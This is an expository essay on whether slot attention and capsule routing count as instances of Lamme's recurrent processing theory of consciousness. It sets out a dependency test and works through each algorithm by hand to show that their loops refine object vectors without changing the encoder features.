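# One-way refinement of object slots and feedback that changes early visual features

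## The theory, the models and the question

Slot attention and capsule networks are artificial neural networks that divide an image into objects. They start with a crude division, compare it with features that an earlier part of the network has computed, and revise it over several rounds. The visual cortex of humans and other primates also works by repetition, but its later areas send signals back to the earlier ones and change their activity. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, has argued for more than two decades that this feedback makes vision conscious. His view is called recurrent processing theory.

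The models and the cortex both use loops, so the models might count as small artificial instances of Lamme's theory. The obvious objection is that the models' loop revises the descriptions of objects but never changes the underlying image features. Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on how the models compute, which anyone can check, and partly on what Lamme's theory requires, which is harder to settle.

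### One image through a visual hierarchy

Neuroscientists describe the visual cortex as a hierarchy of areas. The lowest is V1, the primary visual cortex, whose neurons respond to small local features, such as an edge at a particular angle and position. Higher areas respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Some neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, near the top, respond to whole objects or faces.

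*Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) uses a toy network with three areas to define the connections between such areas. A feedforward connection carries an area's output to the next area up. A lateral connection carries the output back into the same area, where it influences the next step of processing. A feedback connection carries the output down to a lower area, where it influences the processing.

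Suppose the image is a photograph of a bicycle with a large board leaning against it, so that only the wheels show. In the feedforward sweep, which comes first, V1 neurons respond to short stretches of rim and spoke, the next areas respond to curves, and inferotemporal neurons begin to respond about 80 to 100 milliseconds after the photograph appears. Lamme estimates in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that each level takes only about 10 milliseconds, and that information about the image reaches the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Meanwhile, lateral connections inside V1 let a neuron that responds to one stretch of rim influence a neighbour that responds to the next.

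Feedback begins before the sweep ends. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014) reviews the evidence on timing. An area can send signals down to its immediate neighbour within about 10 milliseconds of its first response, and most reports find that feedback reaches V1 at around 100 milliseconds. Signals that reflect attention come from the frontal and parietal areas and reach early visual areas later, after 150 milliseconds at the earliest and more often between 200 and 300.

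Wyatte and colleagues propose that the wheels of the half-hidden bicycle at first excite only some of the inferotemporal neurons that respond to bicycles. Those neurons send signals down to earlier areas, where they excite neurons for the parts that usually accompany bicycle wheels (a frame, handlebars and a saddle), although the photograph shows none of them. The earlier neurons then excite more of the inferotemporal bicycle population, until its response looks much like the response to a complete bicycle. This example is hypothetical and was not recorded in a brain, but it illustrates feature-changing feedback, in which a signal from a later stage alters the activity of an earlier stage while the system is still processing the same image.

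One can redraw any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps so that its feedback seems to disappear. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain this method, which engineers call unrolling. It makes a copy of every area for each time step and lays the copies out in a row. A feedback connection from area 3 to area 1 then becomes a forward connection from area 3 at the first step to area 1 at the second. The unrolled network computes exactly what the original did, but all its arrows point the same way, so their direction doesn't show whether the model has feedback. The model has feedback if the activity of a later copy of an early area depends on an earlier copy of a late area. On the account just given, this is true in the bicycle example.

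### Encoders, slots and capsules

The object models also have a hierarchy, though a shorter one. The lowest level is the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features. It is usually a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them. The encoder produces a feature map, a grid of vectors (lists of numbers) with one vector for each image location. In slot attention, a slot is one of a small set of vectors that compete to represent the objects in the image. Given the bicycle photograph, one slot might win the locations with the wheels and another the locations with the board, and each slot is then updated using the features it has won. Capsule networks instead use capsules, which are groups of units whose joint activity represents a part or an object together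 with its properties, such as position and tilt. Lower capsules represent parts, such as wheels, and higher capsules represent wholes, such as bicycles. A number called the routing coefficient sets how much of a lower capsule's output goes to a given higher capsule. The network revises these coefficients over a few rounds to favour wholes on which several parts agree.

Both families therefore have algorithmic recurrence, meaning that they apply the same operation repeatedly to its own output. The objection concerns the direction of this recurrence. In one-way refinement, a loop repeatedly updates object vectors from features that it never changes. The dependency test distinguishes this from feature-changing feedback. The test is to alter a slot or a higher capsule at one step, change nothing else, and see whether any encoder activity differs at a later step. In the bicycle photograph, feature-changing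 feedback would require a slot that had settled on "bicycle" to change the features where the board hides the frame. During training, errors in the slots do lead to changes in the encoder's weights, but those changes affect how the network processes later images, and the test concerns the image it is processing now.

### Recurrent processing theory in outline

The theory grew out of measurements of timing. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, observed that a new image activates many visual areas very rapidly. After this first sweep, lateral connections and feedback change the neurons' tuning, meaning which stimuli they respond to and how strongly. Lamme then based a claim about consciousness on the difference between the first sweep and this later processing.

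Lamme's recent statement of the theory appears in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a paper by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues that grew out of a public debate in 2022 and gives proponents of five theories a section each. In his section, Lamme sorts visual processing into four stages, according to whether it is feedforward only or recurrent, and whether it stays within the visual areas or extends to the frontal regions that serve thought, action and report.

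| | Within visual areas | Extending to frontal regions |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward only** | Stage 1: neurons extract features such as colour, motion and orientation. Unconscious. | Stage 2: the sweep goes on to prepare actions. Still unconscious. |
| **Recurrent** | Stage 3: higher and lower visual areas exchange signals and organise the scene. Conscious experience. | Stage 4: the exchange spreads across the brain. The person can also attend to the experience, remember it and report it. |

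The top row is based on evidence that signals from a stimulus can travel far through the brain without the stimulus being seen. Neurons in anaesthetised animals still respond to both simple and complex features. In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so quickly that the viewer does not see the first, yet unseen faces still activate an area that specialises in faces. Unseen stimuli can even reach frontal regions and trigger the inhibition of an action. In contrast, recordings from visual cortex show signs of recurrent exchange when animals are awake, but not under anaesthesia or masking.

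In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) also proposes that the sweep extracts features and categories, while recurrent connections carry out perceptual organisation, grouping the elements of an image into objects and separating the objects from their background. (The paper's own four stages, which grade how visible a stimulus is, are not the four in the table.) For example, certain cells fire for faces as opposed to houses or animals, but seeing a face also requires joining its colour, shape, depth and movement to the category "face", which Lamme thinks the sweep cannot do.

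The boundary between stages 3 and 4 is the most disputed part of the theory. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is having an experience, from access consciousness, which is having the content available for reasoning, memory and report. Lamme holds that local recurrence may be enough for an experience and that only report needs wider recurrence. Global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so its supporters place consciousness at stage 4.

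An experiment Lamme described in 2006 shows why data do not easily decide between them. Subjects watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels, while the textured background sometimes contained square figures. Afterwards half the subjects said they had seen no squares, even though the squares had produced recurrent interactions between several visual areas in their brains. Monkeys gave a comparable result. When experimenters added more trials without a figure, the monkeys became more reluctant to report one, and recurrent signals appeared in V1 even when they failed to report a figure that was present.

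Lamme admits that the subjects' reports cannot show whether they saw the squares and forgot them or never saw them, since a report needs attention and memory as well as experience. He proposes giving neural evidence the same weight as behaviour. Activity in frontal neurons does not produce awareness when masking has cut off recurrence, so recurrence seems to be what matters. He even suggests that consciousness could be defined as recurrent processing, though he does not claim that this definition is ultimately correct. A critic can fairly reply that his conclusion depends largely on the choice of definition. But the dispute is mainly over whether local recurrence is *sufficient* for experience. The case against slots and capsules needs only the claim that recurrence is *necessary*, which Lamme already described in 2006 as a view gaining acceptance.

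### The argument

1. Recurrent processing theory requires a recurrent exchange that reaches early visual representations. Later stages must change the activity of early ones while the system processes the same image.
2. Slot attention and capsule networks update only their object vectors, along with the weights that share out features among them. The early features stay as the encoder first computed them.
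3. Therefore slot attention and capsule networks are not instances of recurrent processing theory.

Premise 2 is about engineering. We can check whether it is true of a given model by reading the algorithm or running the dependency test, without taking a position on consciousness. The answer may vary between models, since an engineer can add a connection from the slots back into the encoder.

Premise 1 is about how to interpret the theory, so running a model cannot settle it, but it has a good deal of support. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, read the theory as requiring top-down feedback through which a system influences its own processing layers. Critics of the theory read it in much the same way. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* says that theories of this family all require feedback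 from higher visual areas to V1, and then rejects that requirement. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives a slightly looser formula, in which a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. This is looser because the stage that receives the feedback only has to come before the stage that sends it, and need not be near the start of processing. Lamme himself counts lateral connections as well as feedback as carriers of recurrence, which is one reason the theory has competing readings.

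The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the encoder's features correspond to early visual areas and the slots or higher capsules to later ones. This is a fairly natural comparison, but an encoder can be many layers deep, and someone might argue that its final feature map corresponds to something well above V1.

### Being an instance and being conscious

Whether a model is an instance of the theory and whether it is conscious are separate questions. If the argument above is sound, a slot model lacks something that recurrent processing theory requires. It follows that the model has no experience only if the theory is also right about what experience needs. Even a model with ample feedback into its encoder would be conscious only if such feedback is sufficient for experience in a computer as well as in a cortex. Lamme's position on computers is fairly open. The summary table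 in Mudrik and colleagues lists his theory as functionalist, with recurrent interactions as the way most brains happen to carry out the relevant functions.

The theory has serious opponents. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, doubts that recurrent processing is either necessary or sufficient. People may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, and studies of perceptual suppression have found recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that the viewer does not see. In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the brain. They had predicted that later pulses, which should interfere with recurrence, would suppress conscious perception, but they found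 that it depended critically on early activity too. A defender can answer that recurrence needs input from the feedforward sweep, so disrupting the sweep would also disrupt recurrence. The researchers anticipated that answer and thought the distinction between enabling consciousness and constituting it was hard to maintain.

The report by Chandaria and colleagues shows how much such disagreement matters for a verdict on a machine. They built a statistical model that combines confidence in various theories with evidence about a system. For current large language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories the user trusted and how the user read the evidence. The researchers present this spread as a measure of sensitivity to assumptions, not as a real range of probabilities.

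## What slot attention updates and what it leaves fixed

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention as a module that sits on top of an encoder and turns a feature map into a small set of object vectors. The algorithm takes about ten lines of pseudocode, so it is easy to check whether its loop ever changes the features.

### The algorithm line by line

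The encoder runs first. In the original model, it is a convolutional network that also adds position information, so each feature vector encodes both what the network found and where. The vector at image location n is xₙ. Before the loop starts, the algorithm applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. This is the only step in the algorithm that overwrites the features, and it does not use the slots.

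The algorithm then draws its starting slots at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Training sets the mean and spread of this distribution, and all the slots share them, so no slot starts out reserved for bicycles or for boards. The slots have to start out different from one another because the rest of the procedure treats them all alike, and two identical slots would stay identical.

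Three learned linear maps come next. Two of them act on the features, turning each xₙ into a key, which the algorithm matches against the slots, and a value, which the slots take in. The other map turns each slot sₖ into a query. Keys and queries have the same number of entries, D, so the algorithm can multiply them entry by entry and add up the products (a dot product). The match between location n and slot k is

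mₙₖ = (keyₙ · queryₖ) / √D

A softmax turns these matches into shares:

aₙₖ = exp(mₙₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mₙⱼ)

The sum runs over all the slots j, so the shares at each location add up to one. The slots "compete" only in the sense that a larger share of a wheel for one slot leaves less for the others. Standard attention would take the softmax over locations, so one slot's shares would not limit another's. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, results got much worse on both of their tasks, finding objects without labels and predicting the objects' properties.

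Each slot then collects a weighted mean of the values:

uₖ = Σₙ wₙₖ valueₙ, where wₙₖ = aₙₖ / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

The division by the slot's total share, added up over all locations i, keeps a slot that holds half the image from receiving a far larger update than a slot that holds one small object. Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines the old slot with this mean. A GRU is a small network with learned gates that set how much of the old vector to keep and how much to replace. An optional further step adds the output of a small feedforward network, the MLP:

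sₖ ← GRU(sₖ, uₖ)

sₖ ← sₖ + MLP(LayerNorm(sₖ))

That completes one round. The new slots give new queries, the new queries give new shares, and the loop goes on. The original experiments train with three rounds. (The printed loop header counts from 0 to 3, which read literally would make four, but the text counts from 1.)

| Quantity | What it depends on | Over the rounds for one image |
|---|---|---|
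| Encoder activities and features xₙ | The image | Constant |
| Keys and values | The features | Constant |
| Weights of the linear maps, GRU and MLP | Training on earlier images | Constant |
| Queries | The current slots | Change |
| Shares aₙₖ and weights wₙₖ | Keys and queries | Change |
| Updates uₖ | Weights and values | Change |
| Slots sₖ | The previous slots and the updates | Change |

The keys and values stay the same in every round because neither the features nor the linear maps change. A program can therefore compute them once and store them, although the pseudocode shows this computation inside the loop.

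The rounds still improve how the slots divide the image. After the first round, a slot's attention map covers parts of several objects, and by the second the maps have begun to narrow to individual objects. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, a model trained with three rounds segmented the images better when it ran for more rounds at test time.

### Three rounds by hand

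A small example of the loop has three locations with features (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and two slots that start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses linear maps that leave every vector unchanged, omits the division by √D and the normalisation, and copies the weighted mean straight into the slot instead of using the GRU and MLP.

In the first round, the feature (2, 0) has a dot product of 1.2 with slot 1 and 0.8 with slot 2. The softmax gives slot 1 a share of exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.8)), or 0.599. The middle feature matches both slots equally and splits evenly, and the feature (0, 2) gives slot 1 the remaining 0.401 of the mirror-image case. These shares add up to 1.5. Slot 1 therefore moves to

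(0.599 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.401 × (0, 2)) / 1.5 = (1.132, 0.868)

Slot 2 moves to the mirror image, (0.868, 1.132). Two more rounds of the same arithmetic give the rest of the table.

| Round | Share of feature (2, 0) that goes to slot 1 | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | (1.132, 0.868) | (0.868, 1.132) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
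| 2 | 0.629 | (1.172, 0.828) | (0.828, 1.172) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0.665 | (1.220, 0.780) | (0.780, 1.220) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |

The two slots move apart, one towards the first feature and the other towards the third. If the loop kept running, the share would level off near 0.888. The last column never changes, even when the grouping fails. With the division by √D (√2 here) restored, the pull between slots is too weak for such closely spaced features, and both slots drift towards the overall mean, (1, 1), but the features are still the same three vectors.

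*Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (Joy, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) studies this simplified update with an adjustable sharpness, which the example sets to 1, and shows that it is closely related to soft k-means. In soft k-means, a standard clustering method, each point belongs partly to several clusters, and each cluster centre moves to the weighted mean of its points while the points stay fixed. Slot attention works the same way, with features as the points and slots as the centres.

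How much the learned parts add seems to depend on the features. Joy and colleagues tested the rule on photographs, using features from DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They scored the masks by mean best overlap, which measures how well the best-fitting mask covers each labelled object. The rule with no learned parts scored 37.4, compared with 38.3 for full slot attention. Locatello and colleagues had tried nearly the same simplification on CLEVR6 and found a much larger drop on a different measure, from 98.8 to 75.5 per cent on the adjusted Rand index (ARI). An ARI of 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. They trained their encoder from scratch along with the slots, whereas DINO had already been trained on images. The drop may be smaller with DINO because good features already place the parts of an object close together, so a simple clustering rule can group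 them.

### The dependency test as a derivative

A derivative states the dependency test exactly. Write eₗᵗ for the activity of encoder layer l at step t and sₖᵗ for slot k at step t, and hold the image fixed. In slot attention every layer's activity is a function of the image and the trained weights alone:

eₗᵗ⁺¹ = fₗ(image, weights)

No slot appears on the right-hand side. So

∂eₗᵗ⁺¹ / ∂sₖᵗ = 0 for every layer l, slot k and step t

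and the same holds for any step after t + 1. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, and in some systems a small change might do nothing while a large one crosses a threshold. That loophole is closed here because the derivative is zero whatever values the slots take, so replacing a slot outright would have no effect on the encoder either.

The worked example shows this. Suppose someone overwrites slot 1 with a copy of slot 2 after the first round. In the second round, every feature splits evenly between the slots, so both slots move to (1, 1) and stay there. The intervention permanently destroys the grouping, but the features are still (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

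Other quantities in the loop depend on the slots. In the first round, the derivative of the first feature's share with respect to slot 1 is 0.599 × 0.401 × (2, 0), or about (0.48, 0). What a slot receives from a location is the share multiplied by the value, and this product changes from round to round, which is the most likely source of confusion. The feature itself is the same for every slot and in every round, so the slots "modulate the features" only in the loose sense that they change how much each slot takes from a feature.

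Slot attention has no step that uses the slots to update the features. If the example had such a step, it could add to each feature, after each round, a tenth of the weighted average of the slots, with the feature's shares as the weights. After the first round, the feature (2, 0) would become roughly (2.10, 0.10), and its new value would depend on where the slots had moved. The derivative would no longer be zero, and the second round would use different features from the first.

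The decoder carries information from the slots back towards the image. In the original model, it produces an image and a mask from each slot, then blends the images into a reconstruction of the input. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) brought slot attention to ordinary photographs with DINOSAUR, a model that reconstructs features instead of pixels. The last block of DINOSAUR's encoder supplies both the input to slot attention and the target for the decoder. The decoder thus produces a second grid of feature vectors, the same shape as the encoder's, that depends entirely on the slots. This grid looks much like a top-down prediction of what the early stage should contain.

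The model never replaces the original feature grid with the predicted one. During training, it measures the squared difference between the two grids and adjusts its weights to reduce that difference. After training, the prediction has no role in the loop when the model processes a new image. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) discard the reconstructed features at that stage and read the object masks from the decoder's attention.

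Their decoder mixes encoder features with the slots, so some of its internal vectors are image features that the slots have altered. This does not count as feature-changing feedback under the definition used here, which requires a later copy of the *same* early stage to depend on the slots. The altered vectors belong to the decoder, which has its own layers and weights and runs after slot attention has finished. The encoder's activities do not depend on the slots.

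IODINE, an earlier model and slot attention's closest competitor, did send its loop back through an encoding step. Locatello and colleagues describe it as decoding its object vectors in every round, comparing the result with the image pixel by pixel, and then encoding again, so what it encodes in one round depends on the object vectors from the round before. Slot attention replaced this with a single encoding step followed by iterative attention, which they say is more efficient. Training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, against roughly seven days for IODINE. On these simple scenes, the one-way design was also at least as accurate. Both models scored 98.8 per cent on CLEVR6, and on another set of images, Multi-dSprites, slot attention scored 91.3 per cent against IODINE's 76.7.

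### Three senses of a fixed encoder

Papers on slot models often call the encoder "fixed" or "frozen", which usually means that its weights are not updated during training. Readers can easily mistake this for the property that the dependency test checks.

An encoder may be fixed *across iterations*, meaning that its activity in response to an image stays the same while slot attention updates the slots. This is the sense that matters for one-way refinement. An encoder may also have *frozen weights*, which do not change when the slot model is trained. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) describes DINOSAUR as training slot attention and the decoder while the encoder keeps its pretrained weights. If an encoder instead receives *training gradients*, the slot model's errors change its weights, but its response to any one image still stays the same while the slots are updated.

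The original slot attention model trains its encoder together with its other parts. The encoder's weights change only after the model has finished its three rounds of slot updates, decoded the slots and computed its error, which is too late to affect how it processes the current image.

Slot models differ in whether they freeze the encoder's weights. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* fine-tunes DINOSAUR's encoder to produce FT-DINOSAUR. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) lists the inability to fine-tune the encoder as a common problem of slot models and adds a small layer that adapts the encoder's features instead. Fine-tuning changes the weights over many images, which is different from feedback that changes features, though the phrase "adapting features" can make the two sound alike. FT-DINOSAUR and DINOSAUR can differ in every feature they compute for the same photograph,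 but in both models those features stay the same across all rounds of slot attention.

Frozen weights don't guarantee fixed activity either. The video model *FORCE* (2026) trains its slot module, then freezes it by setting the learning rate to zero before a later stage learns how the objects relate. The frozen module still runs ten iterations of slot attention, and the slots change in each one. An encoder with frozen weights could also give changing responses if its layers received a signal from the slots. In slot models, the encoder's activity stays constant while the slots update because no such connection exists, whether or not its weights are frozen.

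### Slots carried through a video

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) extended slot attention to video in a model called SAVi, which handles each frame in two steps. A corrector, which is slot attention itself, updates the slots from the features of the current frame. A predictor then lets the slots exchange information and estimates where things are heading. The slots for the next frame start from the predictor's output instead of new random vectors.

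Carrying the slots over from one frame to the next makes a large difference. Kipf and colleagues scored how well models separated and tracked objects across whole videos of simple moving shapes. Ordinary slot attention, which started afresh in each frame, scored 7.3 per cent because nothing kept each slot on the same object. SAVi, which carries its slots over, scored 92.8 per cent. In such a model, what a slot contains now depends on what it contained many frames ago.

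The features have no such history. Sabri and colleagues write the standard pipeline for frame t in three lines, here with x for the frame, H for the features and S for the slots:

Hₜ = ViT(xₜ)

Sₜ = SlotAttn(Hₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Ĥₜ = Decoder(Sₜ)

ViT is the vision transformer used as the encoder. The previous slots appear in the second line but not the first, so ∂Hₜ₊₁/∂Sₜ is zero for a fixed video. The features change between frames only because the frames differ. If a cyclist rides behind a parked van, a slot may keep representing the bicycle while it is hidden, and may be ready to track it when it reappears. Meanwhile, the encoder computes the same van features at the van's location as it would if the bicycle had never been there.

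Some newer models connect slots and features more closely, but the slots still don't change the features. *Cycle Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that uses both the previous slots and the new frame's features to set the next starting slots. Information from the features now reaches the slots by two routes, but the encoder still computes those features without input from either. Sabri and colleagues found that they could do without the recurrence. In one version of their model, slot attention runs only on the first frame, and the decoder uses the same slots to find each object again in every new frame. Updating the slots at each frame worked better, but the simpler version shows that the encoder can process each frame whether or not the slots are updated.

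Slots can influence later features only through actions in the outside world. *SlotDiT* (Plepi and Behnke, 2026) uses slots to predict how a scene will unfold and tests the predictions in controlling simulated robots. If a robot acts on what its slots contain, its action changes the next camera image and therefore the next features. Similarly, a person who turns to look at a noise changes the activity of their visual cortex, but the head turn is not a feedback connection. The dependency test holds the input fixed to exclude this kind of influence.

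### How little of the work the loop does

The loop is also a very small part of these models. Kim, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention*, measured what share of DINOSAUR's computation each part uses.

| Part of DINOSAUR | Share of floating-point operations |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 71.26% |
| Slot attention | 0.64% |
| Decoder | 28.10% |

The total is 47.32 billion operations, so slot attention takes about 0.3 billion. Kim and colleagues' measurements provide an independent check, because their model runs slot attention a second time with rescaled values and uses 47.62 billion operations, 0.3 billion more. The second run increased processing time on 5,000 test photographs from 70.5 to 71.4 seconds.

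The one-way design is attractive partly because repeating the loop adds little computation, since the encoder, which uses most of it, runs only once. If each of the three rounds needed its own pass through the encoder, the encoder alone would take about 101 billion operations, and the whole model would need roughly 2.4 times as much computation as it does now. This estimate is for the most thorough form of feedback, and a lighter form might rerun only the last few layers. The loop's small share of the computation is not in itself evidence against treating slot models as instances of Lamme's theory. On the reading relevant here, the theory concerns where recurrent signals go, and a connection that used very little computation could still reach the early features.

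Running more rounds of slot attention does not always help. When Kim and colleagues ran DINOSAUR with six rounds instead of three, its ARI for foreground objects on everyday photographs fell from 34.8 to 28.5. The extra rounds use the same features as the first three, so they cannot add distinctions that those features lack.

### The usual design in 2026

Slot attention dates from 2020, and most current models replace its original small convolutional encoder with a large pretrained vision transformer, typically DINO or its successor DINOv2. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) uses DINOv3. The order of operations has not changed. The encoder computes features, slot attention gathers them into slots, and a decoder reconstructs the input or its features. Zhao and colleagues describe this order as encode, aggregate, decode, and report that most existing methods for images follow it.

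Four other papers from this year also refine slots without sending them back into the encoder. *LinSlot* (2026), which looks for separate attributes such as colour inside slots, follows the same sequence with a convolutional encoder. *FORCE* reads DINOv2 features with five slots. *EgoLAM* (2026), which learns about actions from videos of hand and head movements, uses a predictor to initialize the next frame's slots and then refines them with that frame's features, much as SAVi did five years earlier. *SlotDiT* extracts its slots in the same way, then passes them to a separate generative model. This is a small sample, but the papers come from different groups with quite different aims.

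The more inventive proposals also keep information flowing only from the encoder to the slots. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) observe that slot attention usually reads only the final layer of the transformer, although earlier layers also hold useful information. Their model runs a separate slot attention module on each of several layers, matches the slots that cover the same object, and fuses them. In one of their photographs, the tenth layer put a dog and a person into a single slot, later layers separated the two but added background clutter, and the fused slots gave a cleaner outline than either. The slots read from these intermediate layers but do not change them. The dependency test covers every encoder layer, and the derivative is zero for the intermediate layers as well.

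*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that merges two slots if they cover the same object after the third round, weighting each by how much of the image it holds. This improves segmentation on several benchmarks. But when the encoder gives similar features to neighbouring or partly hidden objects, the slots for different objects can overlap, and the method may merge them. The paper attributes this weakness to the frozen DINO features, which capture what kind of object is at a location better than which individual object it is. If two bicycles leaning against each other receive nearly the same features, a slot that has begun to settle on one of them cannot make those features more distinct.

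## What capsule routing updates and what it leaves fixed

The papers that introduced capsule networks describe their routing loop as feedback from higher capsules to lower ones. If the loop were feedback in the sense neuroscientists use, capsule networks would pass the dependency test that slot attention fails. We can check this by looking at which quantities the loop overwrites.

### Dynamic routing step by step

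Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its encoder has two convolutional layers, and the second arranges its output into 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each, called primary capsules. Above them are ten higher capsules, one for each digit. The length of a capsule's vector represents the probability that its part or object is in the image, and the vector's direction encodes properties such as tilt and stroke thickness. Training ties each higher capsule to one kind of object, whereas any slot can take on any object.

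The network computes the lower capsules once. It then multiplies the output uᵢ of each lower capsule i by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ for each higher capsule j:

pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

Capsule papers call the result a prediction or a vote. It estimates the whole's vector from the part. For example, a wheel at a certain place and angle implies a bicycle at a certain place and angle. The matrices stay the same while the network processes an image, so the predictions depend only on the image and on earlier training.

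Routing starts after that. Every pair of a lower and a higher capsule has a score bᵢⱼ that begins at zero. Each round of routing has four steps.

1. A softmax turns the scores into routing coefficients, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The sum runs over the higher capsules, so the coefficients of each lower capsule add up to one.
2. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions made for it, weighted by the coefficients: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ.
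3. A "squashing" function shortens this sum to a length below one and keeps its direction: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).
4. The network measures the agreement between each prediction and the higher capsule's new output, pᵢⱼ · vⱼ, and adds it to the score bᵢⱼ.

In the first round, all scores are zero, so each lower capsule divides its output equally among the higher ones. A network that stops after this round is an ordinary feedforward network. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds, and by the fifth round the scores in their trained network changed by only about 0.00001 on average.

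The published procedure takes the predictions as input and returns the higher capsules' vectors. It does not change the lower capsules or the predictions.

### Two wheels and a wheelbarrow

Suppose that, in the photograph of the half-hidden bicycle, one lower capsule responds to the front wheel and another to the rear wheel, and that the two higher capsules represent a bicycle and a wheelbarrow. Both lower capsules predict (1.1, 0) for the bicycle. For the wheelbarrow, the front-wheel capsule predicts (0.7, 0) and the rear-wheel capsule predicts (0, 0.7). These two predictions point in different directions because no single wheelbarrow would have a wheel in both places.

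In the first round every coefficient is 0.5. The bicycle capsule's sum is (1.1, 0), which squashing shortens to about (0.55, 0). The wheelbarrow capsule's sum is (0.35, 0.35), which shrinks to about (0.14, 0.14). The front wheel's agreement with the bicycle capsule is therefore 1.1 × 0.55, or about 0.6, and its agreement with the wheelbarrow capsule is 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.1. These become the new scores, and the softmax gives the bicycle a coefficient of

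exp(0.6) / (exp(0.6) + exp(0.1)) = 0.62

which leaves 0.38 for the wheelbarrow. The rear wheel's coefficients come out the same by symmetry. The table follows the front wheel for three rounds, with its capsule's output set at (0.6, 0.3).

| Round | Coefficient to bicycle | Coefficient to wheelbarrow | Length of bicycle capsule | Length of wheelbarrow capsule | Output of front-wheel capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
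| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.12 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.3) |

The coefficients change quickly because the scores accumulate. By the third round, the bicycle's score includes the agreements from both earlier rounds. Slot attention instead recomputes its shares from the current slots each round, without adding scores from earlier rounds.

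The dependency test gives the same result as it did for slots. If someone overwrote the bicycle capsule with zeros after the first round, the front wheel's coefficients would become 0.48 and 0.52 instead of 0.62 and 0.38, so the wheel would count slightly more towards the wheelbarrow than towards the bicycle. The front-wheel capsule's output would still be (0.6, 0.3), and everything below it would also stay the same.

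### What capsule papers mean by feedback

Sabour and colleagues write that when a prediction matches a possible parent's output, "there is top-down feedback which increases the coupling coefficient for that parent". The higher capsule's output thus affects the coupling coefficient (their name for the routing coefficient), which scales the connection between two capsules. The lower capsule then contributes more to that parent, which changes the parent and may raise the agreement between the two further. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), also uses "feedback" to mean an increase in the routing weights between a higher capsule and the lower capsules whose votes agree. Its version of the algorithm computes the votes before the loop.

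The routing update resembles a change in the strength of a neural connection more than a change in a neuron's firing. Activity in the primary capsule layer stays the same in every round. As in slot attention, only the amount that gets through changes, here from 0.5 to 0.76 times the wheel's prediction. If a second set of higher capsules read the same wheel capsule, it would receive the same vector whatever the first set had done, whereas a change in the wheel capsule's own activity would reach both sets.

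The difference matters when part of an object is hidden. In Wyatte and colleagues' account of the half-hidden bicycle, feedback excites earlier neurons for the frame and saddle. Routing cannot do this. A frame capsule that finds no frame in the image has an output near zero, and that output stays near zero however active the bicycle capsule becomes. The frame capsule's predictions are therefore also near zero, and routing cannot amplify them because a routing coefficient never exceeds one.

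Redirecting fixed features can still improve accuracy considerably. Sabour and colleagues tested networks on overlaid pairs of handwritten digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80 per cent on average. A network with three rounds of routing had an error rate of 5.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for one round and 8.1 per cent for a conventional convolutional network with about twice as many parameters. On single digits, the extra rounds helped much less, reducing the error from 0.29 to 0.25 per cent. When the researchers removed an additional training task, redrawing the digit from its capsule, three rounds did no better than one.

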